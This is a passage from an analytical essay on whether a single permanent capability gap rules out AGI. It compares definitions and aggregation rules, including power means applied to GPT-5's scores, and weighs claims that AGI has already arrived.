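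Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, someone who carried out one step of a computation every second for 120 years, without sleeping, would complete about 3.8 billion steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second could do the same number in less than four seconds.

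The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that people are finite, partly specialized and worse than computers at chess. They disagree about what to compare people with. Human ability is minute compared with the range of all possible problems, but enormously broad compared with the abilities of a calculator or a chess engine. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many researchers make the second comparison and argue that people can be generalists without being the best at everything.

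Neither position does much to support the impossibility argument. Hassabis describes today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines too, so if that were enough for generality, AI would already have it. But coverage requires good performance within a practical amount of time, and being able to learn something eventually doesn't guarantee that. LeCun dislikes the term AGI but believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. A reader commenting in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", and adds that most people would call that AGI.

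### What happens when the circle becomes a star

Fraser's first drawing, which shows human ability as a circle, suggests that people have a complete form of intelligence and AI a defective one. Replacing the circle with a star makes that suggestion much weaker, because people and AI then each have gaps where the other is strong. Romero describes three results that can coexist: AI replaces people where their strengths overlap, assists them where only AI is strong, and needs their help where only people are strong.

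The condition for coverage hardly changes, though, because it never required the human levels to be equal. AI has less to do where people are weak and as much as before where they are strong.

In the earlier calculation, AI's five-pointed star had to grow to 2.62 times its original size to cover a circle drawn around its tips. If human ability is instead a star of the same size, the growth needed depends on which way its tips point. If they point in the same directions as AI's, AI covers the human star from the start. If they point into AI's notches, where AI is weakest, AI still has to grow to 2.62 times its original size, even though the human star has only 36% of the circle's area.

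Moravec's account of evolution suggests that the real stars are closer to the second arrangement, with humans strong in perception and movement, where machines have been weak. Romero adds that the human star is biologically static, since a modern researcher's brain has the same structure as a hunter-gatherer's from 50,000 years ago. This partly supports the word "fixed" in premise 4, although culture and education have changed what people can do with those brains.

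Uneven human ability also makes it harder to use AI's gaps as proof that it isn't general. If any gap disqualifies a system, then people, who can't echolocate or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, aren't general either. Defining AGI purely as covering what humans can do is coherent and avoids this problem. But "general" then means "at least as broad as people", and falling short of that wouldn't show that AI lacks some deeper property that people have.

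### Bodies, tools and being human

Many definitions of AGI count only cognitive tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to leave out some of the most impressive things people do, such as walking. They mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Including such tasks extends the definition to the area where AI has the least data. It also favors people, because kitchens have handles that fit human hands and, as Romero notes, people built much of the world to suit themselves.

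An AI without a body would fail Wozniak's test however intelligent it was. So would a person paralyzed from the neck down, and nobody would call them less intelligent for it. Failure at a physical task can therefore reflect a lack of either equipment or ability, so a fair test of ability would give the AI a suitable robot. Even Burnell and colleagues, whose framework focuses on cognition, include motor movements in one of their ten faculties.

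Tools can also change the human side of the comparison. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913, and defends it by pointing out that most people can't either. Almost anyone can with a calculator. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but acknowledge that both would normally have tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to take the tests under the same conditions, with the same access to outside tools. They would also test an AI with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

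AI itself is the most awkward tool to allow. If people may use the best AI, the human level on each task rises as AI improves, so the region is no longer fixed. Suppose that on every task a person either works alone or hands the whole job to the AI, and always makes the better choice. The human level is then the higher of *h*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ, and AI reaches it exactly when *a*ᵢ ≥ *h*ᵢ, which is the original condition. Coverage becomes harder only on tasks where a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. If people could always add something, AI on its own would never catch up, even if it was far better than any person working without it. But a person and an AI can also do worse together than alone, as happened when GPT-4 misled consultants on the brand strategy case.

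Some tasks seem to require being human. In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero suggests that AI might one day take over even thinking about oneself, feeling and loving, if people gave it a body, senses and some form of consciousness. Comforting a dying person is partly a matter of performance, since others can judge whether the person felt less afraid, but whether the comforter feels anything is a separate question. Goldfeder and colleagues note that an AI could pass every test of performance and still have no inner experience. They leave inner experience out because no test could settle whether an AI has it. A capability profile also leaves it out, because the profile records levels of performance.

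Other tasks exclude machines by definition. A robot could run 26.2 miles faster than any person and still not win a marathon open only to humans, and no machine can be a child's biological grandmother. Including such tasks on the list would guarantee a permanent gap and make premise 3 true. It would also make AGI impossible however capable AI became, just as no human, however skilled, can be a bat's mother.

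## How the definition of AGI decides whether a gap rules it out

A task that no machine could ever do, such as being a child's biological grandmother, rules out AGI only if AGI requires success at every task. Many published definitions require less. Suppose an AI beats the human baseline on 99 of 100 tasks and will always score zero on the last one. If the baseline stays fixed, whether the AI counts as AGI depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the 100 scores into one answer.

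### What each rule does with one gap

If AGI must be able to do every task, this AI will never qualify. Premise 5 of the geometric argument uses this definition, as does Korinek and Suh's economic model.

Other definitions require almost every task. Todd's 2026 newsletter essay *Do we already have AGI?* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whose definition requires an AGI to match or beat people at "nearly all" cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis has used the phrase "pretty much any cognitive task". Neither definition includes a number. If "nearly all" means 95 tasks out of 100, an AI that fails only one task qualifies, and it could fail four more and still qualify. But a missing ability rarely affects just one task. If ten of the tasks depended on lasting memory, an AI without it could pass at most 90 and would fall short.

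OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the value of the work it can do, requiring systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, point out that this leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. Suppose all jobs are worth the same, and an AI lacks only one task, which makes up 1% of the value of all work but is a step in 60% of jobs. The AI outperforms people at 99% of the work if it is counted by task, but can do only 40% if it is counted by whole jobs. Todd reads the charter more strictly still, as requiring that employers prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

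Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores on ten abilities and set AGI at 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks on every ability. One lasting gap therefore blocks AGI under this definition too, and the AI in the example would stay at 99% forever. Strengths can make up for a gap only if the pass mark is below 100% or if scores above the human level earn extra credit. With extra credit, an AI that was twice as good as people at one task, equal to them at 98 and scored zero on the last would average 100%.

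Morris and colleagues treat generality as a minimum level of ability across tasks, which a system can exceed in some areas. They build on an earlier Google DeepMind scale, which Todd also describes. On this scale, a system is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it matches the 90th percentile. A gap therefore limits the level of AGI a system can reach. If the minimum were strictly the system's lowest score, the AI in the example would be at the very bottom. In practice the scale must be applied less strictly, because in 2025 its creators rated current systems "emerging AGI", the level below competent, although GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage.

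François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, judges intelligence by learning instead of performance. In a 2019 paper, he measured it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* contrasts this view with the more common one that general intelligence is a broad set of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer to measure how fast a system learns, because a list of skills to test would never end.

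If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, whether the gap rules it out depends on why the AI scores zero on the last task. If nobody has trained it on that task, the gap doesn't count against it. If it can't learn the task, it fails the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, which covers any task humans can do, but it could still be a very efficient learner by Chollet's measure. There is also no natural threshold for learning speed, so someone has to choose one.

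| Rule | Does one lasting gap block AGI? |
|---|---|
| Every task | Yes. |
| Almost every task | Only if enough tasks depend on the missing ability. |
| Most economically valuable work | Only if it keeps AI from outperforming people at half or more of the work. |
| Average of capped scores, with a pass mark of 100% | Yes. |
| Average with a lower pass mark | No, if the other scores are high enough. |
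| Floor with strengths above it | It limits the level of AGI that the system can reach. |
| Ability to learn new tasks | Only if the system can't learn the missing task. |

### GPT-5's ten scores, averaged differently

The rule also affects how close to AGI a system appears to be. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent scores hide complete failures. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. In complex machines, the weakest part often limits the whole. Fourati therefore combines GPT-5's ten scores with a formula called the power mean:

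*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of scores, *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i*, and *p* controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s*ᵢ. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

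| Rule | Two scores, 90% and 10% | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 16% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| Minimum | 10% | 0% | 30% |

Fourati's combined measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, and the published average is 57%, but this makes little difference.

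The geometric mean of 16% is much less reliable. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which makes the true geometric mean 0%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with one millionth, but that choice is arbitrary. A thousandth would have given 31% and a trillionth 4%. The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% with a true zero.

The last column of the table shows Fourati's illustration of a future model that raises its memory storage score from zero to 30% while its other scores stay the same. The ordinary average rises by three points, while the geometric mean more than triples. The choice of average therefore strongly affects how much fixing one severe weakness raises the overall score.

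Which picture is more accurate depends on whether the weakness limits the system's other abilities. GPT-5's lack of lasting memory didn't limit all of them, since the model earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Fourati's analogy with people is therefore weaker for single tests than for work that lasts months, where a system that forgets what it learned will keep repeating its mistakes.

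The stricter rules also make the result depend more on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which is an average of five narrower skills, including a zero for adapting to changed rules. Fourati recalculates this score with a geometric mean and gets 19% or 5%, depending on the weight of each skill. Hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Fourati concludes that the original scores were inflated, but almost any broad ability's score would fall sharply under a geometric mean if someone divided the ability finely enough to find one skill at zero.

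Fourati supports the 24% figure with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale. When Fourati applies the same measure to 17 other benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, although it scored only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Those 17 scores aren't relative to a human baseline either. One of the benchmarks consists of contest problems so hard that GPT-5.1 solved 1% of them, and most people would do no better.

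If no score can exceed 100%, every version of the power mean reaches 100% only when every ability does. Replacing the average with a stricter rule therefore changes how far away AGI seems, but not what counts as AGI.

### Whether 80% is close

Some AI researchers object that if AI's abilities stay uneven, "when will AGI arrive?" has no clear answer, because there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine many. Sarma and colleagues respond that a definition requiring every task stays coherent however uneven AI is. AI just hasn't passed the human baseline everywhere yet. (Language models drafted most of their review, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

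AGI Friday answers a similar objection with a parody called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could ever reach "human-level largeness", since it isn't clear whether this means height, volume or weight, and people differ in all three. But a cargo ship is larger than a person by all three measures. The parody is a good reply to the claim that AGI is meaningless, but it applies less well to today's AI, which is more like a long, thin cable that is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others.

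Sarma and colleagues accept that unevenness makes partial progress hard to interpret. A system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. For example, two AIs might each cover 80 of 100 tasks, but the first fails the rest because it can't open certain files, and the second because it can't remember anything from one week to the next. A programmer might fix the first in an afternoon, while nobody may know how to fix the second. Neither an ordinary average nor Fourati's measure can distinguish the two, because both reflect how large the gaps are and not what causes them.

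Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review discusses, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, but new evidence can't explain a 69-year difference within one survey. Sarma and colleagues also describe the 2047 milestone in two different ways, once as outperforming humans at every task and once as doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A single lasting gap in ability would prevent AI from meeting the first description but might not affect the second.

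### The claim that AGI has already arrived

If AGI doesn't require the ability to do every task, today's AI might already qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in October 2023. They predicted that people would one day see 2023's leading models as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now see the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The ENIAC was slow and unreliable, so the comparison suggests that a machine can be general long before it is good at everything.

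Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can still recognize clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.

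They then argue that nobody should demand more of AI than of an individual person. As Johnson explains in an article for their university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, because no individual can do every cognitive task. They assess AI by three levels of evidence:

- The lowest level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, in which people chat by text and guess who is human, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
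- The expert level includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

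This is a good argument against requiring every task. A person who can't read music or solve equations can still be generally intelligent, so one gap of that sort shouldn't disqualify an AI. The argument is weaker for gaps that almost no adult has. Nearly every adult, for example, can meet a new colleague and remember a month later what they talked about.

David Duffy, a reader of Daily Nous, offers a possible reply by comparing language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think that such a condition means someone lacks general intelligence. This seems right, but most people with severe memory loss couldn't do many of the cognitive tasks that others do, including most jobs. Someone can therefore have general intelligence without being able to do almost everything that others can. The blog post *Turing cycles*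 (2026) accuses Chen and colleagues of treating the two as the same when they switch from the term "general intelligence" to "AGI".

#### Defining AGI by human tasks and then excusing some

Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds a tension in how Chen and colleagues use their definition. They define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this demand an anthropocentric bias. They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent but wouldn't meet Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI, because it couldn't do some things humans do, such as controlling their movements.

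Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows some exceptions. Either answer would deal with this gap, but they also excuse other weaknesses, including made-up answers, slow learning from examples and the lack of independent goals. Each excuse may be reasonable, but a definition that requires the ability to do almost all tasks needs some limit on the number of exceptions.

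According to two further objections on the same page, an AI with no gaps in its performance on human tasks might still lack general intelligence. Tim Maudlin argues that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and thinks the article dismisses this too quickly. The article compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

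#### Two replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, while the argument that AGI has arrived relies largely on benchmarks, which test narrow skills in controlled conditions. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

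That is useful evidence of a difference that matching scores would not show. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that automation by AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow economic effects don't show that a technology lacks ability. Sarma and colleagues report that American factories' productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after they began adopting it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's mathematical proofs, saying that they mostly recombine known techniques and that the problems are sometimes obscure. But Philosophical Multicore's essay reports that AI was settling century-old conjectures by August 2026.

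Todd doesn't mention the *Nature* article, but he answers the general claim by checking early 2026 models against four prominent definitions: Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and the definitions used by Hinton and OpenAI. He concludes that AI met none of them. It was still worse than almost all people at managing projects lasting more than a few days, finding its way around websites, dealing with scammers and learning from more than about a week of experience. The website example may already be out of date, since a later model did well on a test of operating a computer, according to scores listed by Journal du Net.

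Todd's reason for setting the bar at the human level should hold up longer than his examples. AI that can do only part of what people do remains a tool that makes them more productive. AI that can do almost everything would be more like extra workers, and would have much larger effects on the economy and on who holds power. If people call today's AI "AGI", they may conclude that AGI has arrived and changed little, and so fail to prepare for AI that can do almost everything.

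### The charge of moving the goalposts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe that others have weakened the definition of AGI, partly for commercial reasons. The term's history only partly supports this. According to Todd, Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 to contrast with narrow AI, which can do only a small range of tasks. The same year, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in "a wide range of environments". Flexibility is central to both ideas, and an average of benchmark scores can easily miss it. But neither idea requires an AI to do every task a human can, so tolerating some gaps isn't a recent weakening of the definition.

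Economic definitions of human-level AI date back to at least 2005, so they aren't a recent weakening either. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that year that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Nilsson didn't use the term AGI, but his standard is close to OpenAI's later one and, if anything, more demanding, because it isn't limited to "most" of the work.

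Critics of the impossibility argument can object that generality never meant "every task". The early definitions support them, but some people do use the term this way. In the spring of 2026, David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and data science, described AGI as the ability to do anything a human might do at a computer terminal, and said he believed it was possible. A week later, in *Why AGI is impossible*, he reversed his view because he had taken the word "anything" seriously and decided that the definition was too broad for AGI ever to be achieved.

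Bachman argues that reinforcement learning needs consistent rewards. Code either works or doesn't, and most doctors agree on most diagnoses, so AI can learn to program and diagnose well. Experts in fine art don't agree about what is good, so Bachman expects AI always to struggle to reach the human level there. He therefore proposes that the definition of AGI should cover only tasks where professionals agree on what good performance is.

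The argument has two weaknesses. First, human artists also learn without a consensus, and Bachman himself ties part of the difficulty to current training methods. Second, without an agreed standard for good art, there is no agreed human baseline for AI to fall below, so coverage on that task is undefined, which isn't the same as a permanent gap. His narrower definition makes AGI achievable by removing the tasks he expects AI to fail at. He has a principled reason, since nobody could score those tasks reliably, but a reader who cares about art could fairly say that he had lowered the requirements for AGI.

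One way to test such charges is to ask whether people chose their standard before they knew what AI could do. The phrase "almost all" does well on this test, because Hassabis was already using similar wording by 2024. The case for excusing particular gaps does less well, because Chen and colleagues made it when they could see which gaps remained. The same test applies to sceptics. Many researchers had distrusted the Turing test at least since 2014, when a simple chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old boy, but anyone who trusted it until GPT-4.5 passed would have changed their standard.

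However, we can't tell from history which rule is correct. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. An employer deciding whether to replace a whole department needs to know how well a system does the step it is worst at, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know how capable it is of carrying them out. Morris and colleagues warn that very uneven systems could transform society long before their weakest abilities reach the level required for AGI.

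The impossibility argument needs to use the same definition of AGI throughout. If AGI must be able to do every task, one permanent gap rules it out, but an AI that beats people at 99 tasks out of 100 could still exist and do most of their work. If AGI only has to do almost every task, ruling it out takes many permanent gaps or one that affects a large share of tasks, and premise 3 provides only one gap of unknown importance. Someone who shows that AGI is impossible under the first definition and then concludes that AI will always remain a tool has switched definitions.
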